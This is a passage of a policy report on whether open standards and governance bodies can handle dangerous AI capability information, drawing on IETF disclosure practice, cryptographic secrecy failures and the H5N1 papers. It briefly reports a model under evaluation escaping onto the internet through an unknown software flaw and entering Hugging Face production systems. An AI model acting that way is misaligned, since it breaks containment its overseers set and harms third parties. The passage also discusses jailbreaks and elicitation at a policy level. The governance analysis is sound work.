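# Can open multistakeholder governance bodies handle dangerous capability information?

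## Open governance bodies and dangerous capability information

An open multistakeholder body is a forum or standards organisation that brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society and works largely in public. Such bodies wrote many of the standards and policies the internet runs on, and several now work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of what they need to know to govern advanced AI could also help an attacker. Dangerous capability information describes what an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, how someone made the system do it, or what it produced.

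Suppose a working group with a public mailing list has to set a standard for testing whether AI models help with cyberattacks. Such a test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, consists of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and a rule for scoring the model's attempts. The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that testers use to get the model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the group cannot judge a proposed test without seeing both the tasks and the elicitation methods. If members post this material to the list, would-be attackers can read it, and developers can train their models on the tasks, after which the scores mean little. If members keep it off the list, people outside the group have to trust that the standard measures what it should.

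The United States government has chosen secrecy for a test with much the same purpose. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), requires federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had also not disclosed the thresholds, testing methods or reporting procedures, according to *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* by the digital-policy project CADE.

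Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu proposes using research centres that already hold defence contracts and run secure facilities as independent assessors, while keeping the benchmark itself classified.

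### How open the bodies are

A body can let anyone join but keep its papers private, or publish everything but let only a few people make decisions. The table classifies the main bodies by who may join, who may read their papers and who decides.

| Body | Who may join | Who may read its papers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), internet standards | Anyone | Anyone | Participants, by rough consensus |
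| ICANN, domain names | Anyone, in most policy groups | Anyone, for most policy papers | Its board, after advice from the community and governments |
| Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN forum | Anyone who registers | Anyone | Nobody: it makes no rules |
| ISO committees, international standards | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Committee members; later, buyers of the finished standard | National standards bodies, by vote |
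| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, European AI standards | Experts from national standards bodies; European organisations as observers | Participants; outsiders at the public Enquiry | National standards bodies, by vote |
| OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | Organisations in eligible countries that develop or deploy advanced AI | Anyone | Each organisation, about its own report |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Anyone, for finished reports | The 40 members |
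| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other stakeholders | Anyone, for the summary | Nobody: it makes no rules |

The IETF, ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum come closest to full openness. The IETF has no membership, and the public can read every message to a working group. For the IETF, rough consensus means that a very large majority of those who care agree and that the group has dealt with the minority's objections. The hypothetical working group would be in the hardest position here, because it would make its decisions through the discussion on the public list.

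ISO is only partly open. Its members are national standards bodies, and outsiders see little of their work together. ISO's *Policy on communication of committee work to external parties and document retention* (2016) forbids participants to share working documents, minutes or any content from draft standards outside the committee. They may not reveal how another country voted or which people and companies sit in a working group, though they may share committee resolutions. An ISO committee could therefore discuss a sensitive test under its existing rules on who reads what. But the policy protects the drafting process and ISO's copyright, and it includes no check on whether a committee member might misuse a document.

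JTC 21 is the joint committee in which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards for the European Union's AI Act. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally cited counts as complying with the matching part of the law. Participation in the committee is fairly broad. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the November 2025 plenary, including groups for consumers, trade unions, small firms and children's rights. However, only the national members can vote, as CEN and CENELEC's *Development process in CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committees* sets out, and European organisations may attend only as observers.

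Access to documents is more contested. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that minutes and working documents should be public. In its reply, the Commission defended standard-setting as a private, consensus-based activity, which it oversees by sending officials to meetings and conducting a final review. Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC (2025) handed the late drafts to a new, smaller drafting group. The working groups can still comment, and the public Enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. JTC 21 is thus a partly open body that already delegates some work to a smaller group, though it does so for speed rather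 than security.

Anyone can read the reports published under the OECD framework, but the framework is hardly a forum for discussion. It invites organisations to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima process code of conduct for advanced AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found 24 reports by late November 2025, running from 9 to 60 pages. The framework has 39 questions and no fixed format, and each organisation gives as much detail as it is able to share, so organisations need never submit dangerous detail. This flexibility also means readers can hardly compare companies, and Bogen and colleagues call for stronger verification of what companies report.

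Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the scientific panel synthesises existing research on AI outside the military domain, and the Dialogue discusses the results. The panel is independent but selective, with members drawn from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. They may consult outside experts informally, and their findings need no UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Many more people take part in the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026.

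The resolution gives neither body any power to demand test results from a company, so the panel depends on what others publish or choose to tell it. When it released the panel's preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) stressed that governments need evidence before they decide, and that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. The panel's dependence on others makes this problem worse.

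### Information hazards

The risk of discussing dangerous capabilities on a public mailing list is usually called an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information.

Several of Bostrom's distinctions apply to the working group. A *data hazard* lies in specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in the group's case, working attack code. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to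 facts that are already public. Attackers have many possible methods to search through, and a document that identifies the most promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A good standard for testing cyber capabilities would create an attention hazard even if every technique in it were already published.

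Secrecy has its own hazards. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal information may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues ways in which true information can do harm but does not weigh those harms against the benefits of publishing. Calling something an information hazard therefore gives a reason for caution, but a decision to withhold it needs further argument.

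### Software flaws, protocol flaws and biological results

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a particular product, and whoever maintains that product can write a patch. Details of the flaw are very useful to attackers before the patch exists and much less useful once users have installed it, although some users never do. AI testing can uncover such flaws. CADE reports that a model under evaluation at OpenAI got out onto the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that relays requests for code packages, and then entered production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The record of such a test contains a usable attack on somebody else's software.

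A protocol flaw is part of a design that many products share, so programmers reproduce it when they follow the standard correctly. To repair it, the standards body has to change the design, and then every vendor has to change its product. The IETF changes the design, usually in an open working group, but it has no formal way to reach the vendors and does not certify their products. Some of the people who must repair the flaw are therefore in the same public group one might want to hide it from, and a complete repair can take a long time.

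A dangerous biological result, such as a way to make a pathogen more transmissible, may have no fix. Vaccines and treatments, if they are possible, take time to develop and must then reach a great many people. A published sequence or method also stays useful to an attacker as long as the underlying biology stays the same. Unlike secrecy about a software flaw, secrecy about a biological result therefore often has no natural end date.

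AI overlaps with several of these cases. A model can create a software problem by writing an exploit, or a biological one by helping design a pathogen. A trick that defeats the safeguards of many models at once resembles a protocol flaw, because several developers have to act before it stops working.

### Five kinds of information, three questions

Dangerous capability information can be divided into five kinds, which vary widely in how dangerous they are. The least dangerous is the fact that a capability exists, followed by a test score. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published both for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Once someone had directed it and given it initial access, the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. It completed a simulated network called TLO in one of ten attempts, while the best earlier models had completed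 it in six and seven. NIST also explained that the simulation is easier than the real world because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that the designers put there on purpose. Readers can use these details to judge the result without learning what the path is.

Another kind of information is test items and elicitation methods, and another is working output, such as an exploit that a model wrote. The last kind is weaknesses in safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic is preparing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that rates a jailbreak by what it leads to as well as by whether it is possible. Even for jailbreaks, then, a severity rating could circulate more widely than the method.

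Three questions help in deciding how to treat each kind of information. The first is whether anyone can fix the danger. If so, the information need only stay secret until the fix is made. The second is how much the detail adds to what a competent attacker already knows. The third is who needs the detail in order to govern.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offered an early answer to the last of these in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They propose sharing details of training runs only with governments, and evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and developers who contribute information themselves. They admit that the categories of information overlap. For example, a technique for controlling a model is both a safety measure and part of how the developer built it. The experts would have to keep the material highly secure. They do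 not list the general public as a recipient, which is a difficulty for a body that writes for the general public.

The answers below are rough, and some cases will be exceptions. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model.

| Kind of information | Can anyone fix the danger? | How much does the detail add for an attacker? | Who needs it in order to govern? |
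|---|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Sometimes: a developer can restrict a model on its own servers but cannot recall published weights | Little, beyond a hint about where to look | Everyone, including the public |
| A test score | As for the capability itself | Little: mainly which model to choose | Everyone who sets or debates limits |
| Test items and elicitation methods | Partly: testers can write new items, but a method may work on many models | Some for items, often much for methods | Testers, and whoever sets or checks the test |
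| Working output, such as an exploit | Software: usually. Protocols: slowly. Biology: rarely | Most of all | Those who can repair the flaw or prepare a defence |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Often on the developer's servers; hardly ever on published weights | Much, until the developer closes the gap | Affected developers; regulators mostly need the severity |

The working group can manage most dangerous capability information. It can discuss capabilities and scores on its mailing list, and it can write a standard without ever holding a working exploit or a new jailbreak. Test items and elicitation methods are harder to handle because the people who set the test need them, and in this group anyone who subscribes to the list is one of those people. If test items leak, the group can replace them with some effort. But if a method for eliciting attack skills from one model leaks, it may well work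 on the next model too, and revising the standard would not change that.

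## What openness rules require and what they protect

The IETF has long faced a problem like the working group's when handling protocol flaws, because the people who must fix them read the same public mailing lists as everyone else. It normally discusses the flaws on those lists anyway.

### How a protocol flaw reaches the public

Suppose a researcher discovers that attackers can abuse a step in an internet protocol. Following the IETF's guidance, she first identifies the document that contains the flaw, and she can tell from its name whom to contact. A finished specification is named "RFC" followed by a number. A draft whose name begins with "draft-ietf" belongs to a working group, and most other drafts belong to the individuals who wrote them. She then checks whether the working group still exists and, if it does, describes the flaw on its public mailing list.

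The group checks the report and agrees on a repair. A small mistake needs only an erratum, a short published correction that must not change what the community meant when it approved the text. A bigger flaw needs a revised specification or a new document. If the working group has closed, an area director (a senior volunteer who supervises the groups in a field such as security) can set up a new group or sponsor the revision directly. The IETF never edits an RFC after publication, so programmers have to notice the separate document with the repair and then build the repair into their products. The IETF has no formal way to reach vendors, so the public discussion also serves as their warning.

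A researcher who cannot find the right list for reporting a flaw, or thinks a public list is the wrong place, can write to a fallback email address. The address has no public archive, and she can encrypt her message. The security area directors read it and make a "best effort" to deal with it, which may include forwarding the report to a public list. She can ask them to leave out her name. The guidance contains no promise to keep the flaw itself secret and no deadline for a repair.

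The IETF treats flaws in its own computers differently. Under the *Infrastructure and Services Vulnerability Disclosure*, IETF LLC, the company that runs the servers, keeps a report confidential among its staff, contractors and a small team of volunteers. It asks the reporter to keep the flaw confidential too, and aims to repair and publish it within 90 days. The IETF therefore embargoes reports of bugs in its registration system but not reports of flaws in a protocol. This difference is understandable because the company can repair its own server, whereas a protocol repair depends on vendors the IETF may not know about.

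### The ban on confidential contributions

The IETF could not easily promise secrecy even if the area directors wanted to. *Rights Contributors Provide to the IETF Trust* (Bradner and Contreras, 2008), better known as RFC 5378, bars anyone from submitting information that is under any duty of confidentiality, or bringing it into the standards process by another route. If a contributor marks a message as confidential, everyone else can disregard the label. Contributors also vouch that, to the best of their knowledge, the IETF may freely disclose whatever they send. The document is mainly about copyright, because the IETF needs the right to publish and revise other people's text, but the confidentiality rule covers information about dangerous flaws as well as trade secrets.

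The definition of a contribution is broad enough to include remarks in a meeting, emails to any IETF list, and messages to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of area directors that approves standards, or to any member acting on its behalf. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG applied this definition to a complaint that a participant had sent to two area directors. A report to the fallback address also goes to area directors, so it is probably a contribution. The IETF has no duty to publish what it receives, so the directors can hold a report back for a while, but they cannot make a binding promise to do so.

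People bound to secrecy cannot contribute what they know. Soghoian believes the experts behind a US cryptography warning are in that position (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). Similarly, if an AI developer offered its elicitation methods to the hypothetical working group under a non-disclosure agreement, a rule like RFC 5378 would require the group to refuse.

The IESG put the reporting guidance itself through an open consultation from 23 October to 10 November 2020. Its *Call for Community Feedback* (2020) described the fallback address as new and the rest of the guidance as current practice, though perhaps not practice that everyone followed consistently.

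In *Re: Call for Community Feedback* (2020), participant Toerless Eckert praised the description but criticized the process. He expected errata to suit only a small share of cases. In the rest, he thought participants would usually fail to agree on a fix, and a new document would take even longer. He said participants also tended to want evidence that attackers were likely to use a flaw. When he had suggested hardening a protocol earlier that day, the first response was that nobody had seen the attack cause trouble. He proposed one list for discussing and redirecting concerns, another for reports, and a format that is quicker to change than an RFC, such as a wiki. The current guidance includes the single fallback address but neither of his other ideas.

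Another participant replied that flaws differ too much for a fixed process, and thought the IETF had to prevent hostile use of a flaw while keeping pressure on whoever had to fix it. The same participant recalled warning Netscape about its random number generation 18 months before other people found the problem by reverse-engineering the code. The weakness was apparently still there. Publishing too early would have helped attackers, but a vendor may do nothing without the threat of publication.

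The IETF had a chance in 2002 to adopt a disclosure process with deadlines. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed that a vendor confirm a report within 7 days, give a clear response within 10 and try to resolve the flaw within 30. The reporter would give more time to a vendor acting in good faith. The vendor could also ask for a grace period of up to 30 days in which nobody released details that would make attacks easier. Christey and Wysopal recognised that an insecure design might take longer to fix than a coding mistake, and they warned vendors not to rely on missing details for protection, because attackers can infer the flaw from the patch.

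The draft was withdrawn within weeks, after IETF participants objected that the organisation should deal with technical protocols and leave the conduct of vendors and researchers to others. The objection was reasonable because the IETF had no authority over vendors. But it meant that although the IETF could amend its own documents, it had no procedure for coordinating the people who have to act on the amendments.

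### What openness buys

The most familiar argument for openness is that it helps people find errors. A committee can invite the experts it knows, but a public draft also reaches people it doesn't know who have broken something similar. Openness also gives a standards body legitimacy. The IETF cannot compel anyone to use its protocols, and companies have more reason to trust a design if they could inspect it and raise objections before it was final. A less familiar benefit is legal protection, which a closed session could put at risk.

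Standards meetings bring competitors together to agree on what their products should do, and agreements between competitors are the main concern of antitrust law. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held a standards society liable after a committee officer abused his position to harm a competitor. The officer was also an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, the subject his committee covered. He helped arrange an official-looking reply suggesting that a rival's device broke the society's safety code, and his company's sales staff used the reply against the rival.

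Openness makes such schemes harder because rivals can see what the committee is doing and respond. Openness also affects legal liability. The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the antitrust exposure of standards organisations whose procedures include openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Qualifying organisations that notify the authorities face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Act does not extend this protection to participating companies. The European Commission's guidelines on agreements between competitors also favour standard-setting with unrestricted participation and a transparent procedure.

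Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint regarding censorship of MODPOD list*, goes further and argues that the law obliges standards organisations to be open to all interested parties and to try to resolve their objections. But the 2004 Act does not require every organisation to meet its conditions; it offers protection to those that do. A single closed session on a security flaw would be unlikely to make a standards body a cartel, but the body would have a harder time defending itself if the participants were mostly competitors and their decision hurt a company outside the session.

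Export controls create a more immediate difficulty. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. The regulations exempt most unclassified technology that is published, meaning available to the public with no restriction on passing it on (15 CFR 734.7). A post on a public website qualifies, as does unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested public. Some encryption software must meet further conditions. An American engineer can therefore explain a published technique to a Chinese colleague on an open mailing list without a licence.

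In a closed session, the same explanation might need an export licence, depending on the technology, the countries involved and the employers of the people present. American companies met this problem after May 2019, when the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive most technology under US control. Huawei took part in many standards bodies, and some American companies held back from technical discussions because they were unsure what they could lawfully say. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules for standards work involving Huawei in June 2020, and in September 2022 it extended the relief to other listed organisations. The relief covers technology under light controls and certain encryption technology. The resulting standard must also be intended for publication, so a permanently secret annex would have trouble qualifying.

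So if the hypothetical working group met privately to discuss an elicitation method, the organisers might have to check each member's nationality and employer and perhaps exclude some members from that discussion, even though anyone could still join the group. The export rules can also, perversely, make it legally easier to tell the whole world about a dangerous technique than to tell six foreign experts in confidence. This is convenient for an open body, but it does not mean that publication is safer.

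### Two failures of secrecy

The case that openness finds errors is stronger in cryptography than in almost any other field, and two secrets in cryptographic standards illustrate why. The first concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the encrypted traffic.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which one can multiply a point by a whole number but cannot practically work backwards to find the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q, dropping 16 bits, and takes the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next secret number. Now suppose someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person sees one output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recovers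 the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

which contains the generator's next secret number. The attacker can check the guess against the next output and then predict everything that follows.

NIST published the generator in 2006 with values of P and Q that came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and did not explain how the NSA had chosen them. In 2007, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the possible trapdoor, but they could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. NIST still kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from the standard in 2015.

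An open process did not stop this. NIST had published drafts and invited comments, and cryptographers had reported in 2006 that the output was measurably biased. Shumow and Ferguson could analyse the algorithm because it was public, but the origin of Q remained secret. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a member of the drafting group wrote that the NSA had rejected a different way of choosing Q and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Public reviewers found the weakness about a year after publication, but they had no way to make NIST explain Q or withdraw the method.

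People who plant a secret weakness may also lose control of it. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with a different Q. Researchers later found that intruders had changed the Q in Juniper's code in 2012, which could let anyone who knew the matching secret number decrypt traffic.

The second, larger secret was the set of ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure use in many countries. The European standards organisation ETSI published the standard in the 1990s but kept the ciphers secret, requiring manufacturers to sign non-disclosure agreements to obtain them. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue eventually extracted the ciphers from a radio. In 2023, after an embargo of more than a year, they revealed that one of the ciphers, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to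 32 bits. That left about 4.3 billion possible keys instead of about 10<sup>24</sup>, few enough for an ordinary computer to try within minutes.

ETSI responded that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption when it designed the standard. But most users could not find out how weak TEA1 was, while an attacker could have done so at any time by taking a radio apart. Later in 2023, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers. Secrecy had prevented outside review of TETRA for more than two decades. Outsiders did review Dual_EC_DRBG, but the institution did not act on their review.

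How far these cases apply to dangerous capability information is debatable. A well-designed cipher stays secure when attackers know everything about it except the key, so publishing its design does defenders little harm. Publishing a working exploit, or an elicitation method that reliably produces one, gives attackers something they can use. But the rules for scoring a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the reasons for setting a threshold, are more like a cipher. If they fail as soon as outsiders read them, they were probably poor to begin with. The cases more strongly support having an AI standards group publish the origin of every number in its standard, even if it withholds the test items.

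### Whether openness protects dissent

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues that participants can speak freely in an open process and still get no answer. His dispute with the IETF concerns TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. A large enough quantum computer would break the method that TLS has long used to agree on keys, so the IETF is adding ML-KEM, a method that NIST standardised to resist such computers. Many engineers prefer a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an older method and stays secure unless both are broken. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies ML-KEM on its own. Bernstein considers this a needless risk and believes the NSA is behind it.

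The chairs of the TLS working group declared rough consensus to adopt the draft in April 2025. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), Bernstein counted 20 people in favour, 2 conditionally in favour and 7 against, and complained that an area director had instead described 67 responses with "a few dissenting opinions". He then took the matter through the IETF's appeals process, arguing among other things that its promise of "extreme transparency" barred area directors from discussing his complaint in private.

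The IESG denied the appeal in October 2025. It said that its members may talk privately as long as they publish their decisions and the reasons for them, and that privacy helps people speak frankly and change their minds. It did not rule on whether consensus had existed, because it found that Bernstein had not filed a valid complaint. After he appealed again, the IESG (2025) accepted that the question was still open and passed it to the responsible area director, Paul Wouters. Wouters had already defended the chairs' position in an early reply to Bernstein, and he upheld their decision.

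Bernstein then appealed to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the next level up, which denied the appeal in 2026. According to a clarification relayed by Wouters (2026) in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board also found that the area director's first description of the adoption call was inaccurate and that a more precise account had followed. Bernstein was therefore right about the record, and he could prove it because the list was public, but the board made no finding of bad faith and did not overturn the consensus.

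His objections may have had more effect on the timetable. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), the chairs found in December 2025 that there was no consensus to publish after a last call, the final round of comments within a working group. A chair declared rough consensus in July 2026, after two more last calls. Andrew Lee, who opposed the draft, claims in the thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the second went 22 to 21 against publication and that the chairs never released the count. He also complained that an NSA employee's first appearance on the list was to support the draft.

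Rich Salz, who had also opposed adopting the draft, replied in the same thread that the IETF does not hold votes. He wrote that if dozens of newcomers arrived only to register opposition, the chairs could ignore them. This is reasonable, because otherwise either side could win by recruiting people. But it gives chairs wide discretion over whose views matter, and outsiders cannot easily check how they used it.

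Moderation made the dispute more bitter. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* relays Bernstein's report of an official notice in October 2025 that moderators would review his posts. By Lee's account, Bernstein's posts later needed a chair's approval during a last call, which delayed them by up to two business days. The stated reason was a copyright footnote. Salz's explanation is that Bernstein repeatedly refuses to follow the rules of IETF lists. The copyright issue was real, since RFC 5378 requires contributors to let the IETF copy and adapt what they send. But delaying a prominent critic's posts during a last call was likely to look like censorship whatever the reason.

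At the same time, the IETF was rewriting its moderation rules. Bernstein objected that the 2025 draft created a team of five moderators who could impose permanent bans across the organisation, and that it listed "incessant requests for evidence" as an example of disruptive behaviour. Under the draft, holding an opinion outside the rough consensus was not disruptive in itself, but Keith Moore, another participant, feared that moderators could still punish someone for trying to persuade others. The final version, *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026), replaced the older rules in February 2026. In the abstract, Eggert and Lear promise people "kindness and grace, but not endless patience".

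Bernstein's evidence varies in strength. He cites a 2024 survey in which only 31% of 1,060 respondents thought RFCs "almost always" reflect consensus, but the next option was "often", so the figure alone does not show that many distrust the process. In cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), he objects that most members of the IAB work for defence contractors. He counts Google, Cisco and Comcast as defence contractors, and by that standard almost any committee of network engineers would be open to the same objection.

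Bernstein's most persuasive criticism is that IETF working groups do not have to keep a list of objections or officially answer each one. He contrasts this with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose requirements entitle every objector to a written decision with reasons. He wants IETF chairs to track objections in the same way and answer them all before declaring consensus. This would take time, and a determined opponent could prolong the process by filing one objection after another, but it would also help people tell whether the group had considered an argument or just waited for the objector to give up.

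The IESG (2026) asked the whole IETF for final comments on the ML-KEM draft by 13 August, and by October the document was waiting for the RFC editors, to be published as an informational RFC. Opponents failed to stop publication, but the registry entry for ML-KEM on its own will have an "N" in the column for recommended methods, which means that the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. An AI standards group that withheld some of its tests would need Bernstein's written answers more than the IETF does, because its critics could not examine those tests to settle a disagreement.

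## Deciding which information to restrict

An AI standards group deciding which parts of a test to withhold could use a simple rule and publish a detail if its expected help to defenders exceeds its expected help to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the facts needed to apply such a rule. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the detail anyway, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. Defenders gain little if they already knew about the problem, if no good defence exists, or if the defence is too expensive to spread to everyone who needs it.

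### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the working group learns of a method that gets ordinary AI models to break into a common kind of server. Attackers who used it while every server was vulnerable would do 100 units of damage. If the group keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that attackers find the method themselves while every server is still vulnerable, so the expected damage is 40 units. If the group publishes, the chance that attackers have the method rises to 90%, but the software's makers write a fix and 80% of operators install it in time. Attackers can then do only 20 units of damage, so the expected damage is 0.9 × 20 = 18 units, and the group should publish.

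If nobody can write a fix, silence still leads to 40 units of harm, but publication leads to 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the group should withhold the method.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that attackers get the method without publication, *p* the chance that they have it after publication, and *f* the share of servers that the fix protects. Publication helps defenders by *qf*, because it protects those servers from attacks that might have come anyway. It helps attackers by (*p* − *q*)(1 − *f*), because it makes attacks likelier on the servers that are still vulnerable. The group should publish if

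*qf* > (*p* − *q*)(1 − *f*), which simplifies to *p*(1 − *f*) < *q*.

With the numbers above, publishing helps defenders by 32 units and attackers by 10, and is worthwhile as long as the fix reaches at least about 56% of servers. If *q*, the chance that attackers find the method themselves, were only 10%, publishing would do more damage than silence even with the fix on 80% of servers.

The example compares full publication with silence, but the group could also publish a warning without the method. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the available forms of disclosure, since code, for instance, helps low-skilled attackers more than a general idea does. Their framework covers only security, so a standards group would have to weigh scientific progress and public control over research separately.

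The group cannot take back information once it is published, but it can later release information it withheld by mistake. It may never notice such a mistake, however, because the outsiders who could have used the information do not know what was withheld, as was the case for users of TETRA radios. When the estimates are very uncertain, it therefore makes sense to withhold first, provided that somebody is required to review the decision later.

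### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a decision of this kind in 2011. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of the people with confirmed infections had died. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily among mammals. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that it could by each producing a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

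The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers before publication. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general finding but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The advice was not binding, and under federal policy the government could bar publication of such research only by classifying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

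The board was in effect applying the rule to each part of the papers separately. Health officials could prepare for a pandemic if they knew one was possible, and that fact alone would not tell an attacker how to cause it. But some defenders also needed the details, especially the laboratories that monitor flu viruses in birds and people, so the government said it was working on a secure way to give them to people with a legitimate need. The compromise depended on this system, which did not yet exist.

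In January 2012 the researchers paused their experiments for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to Geneva for two days in February, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and the redacted papers under tight security and tried to work out how restricted distribution would operate. Somebody would have to set the criteria for access and decide who met them. The details would then have to reach laboratories in many countries and stay secret there.

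The participants concluded that a system for restricting access faced "insurmountable practical problems". National and international laws complicated it, and health agencies needed the data soon. The methods were also not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for the two papers and preferred to publish them in full after a delay, although it thought the world might need a restricted system in future.

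The point about knowledgeable scientists is weaker than it looks. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can follow a method but could not have devised it. Redaction might have stopped some of them, even if it could not stop an expert in influenza. The practical objections were harder to answer. There was also a political objection that withholding results from countries with H5N1 outbreaks could have discouraged them from sending virus samples. These countries share samples through the WHO, and under a 2011 agreement they were supposed to share in the benefits of the research.

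The researchers revised their papers and clarified their findings, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. The meeting was closed and included a classified briefing and unpublished data on the spread of the virus. This time the board unanimously recommended that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, that Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions be published after further scientific revision.

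The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that its members disagreed about both the risks and the benefits of publishing the revised papers. The majority thought that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details would help with monitoring, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse the work. They doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to use the findings soon. Even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would enable someone to make a virus with both properties.

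The US government accepted the advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government considered Fouchier's paper subject to export controls. He at first vowed to submit it without a licence, which could have led to up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for one under protest. The Netherlands weighed freedom of research against health and safety, cited the American decision, and granted the licence on 27 April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

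Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts that a Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the legal question open. An international standards group could face the same problem if its members agreed to publish something that one member's government forbids that member to send abroad.

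### Reviewing research before it starts

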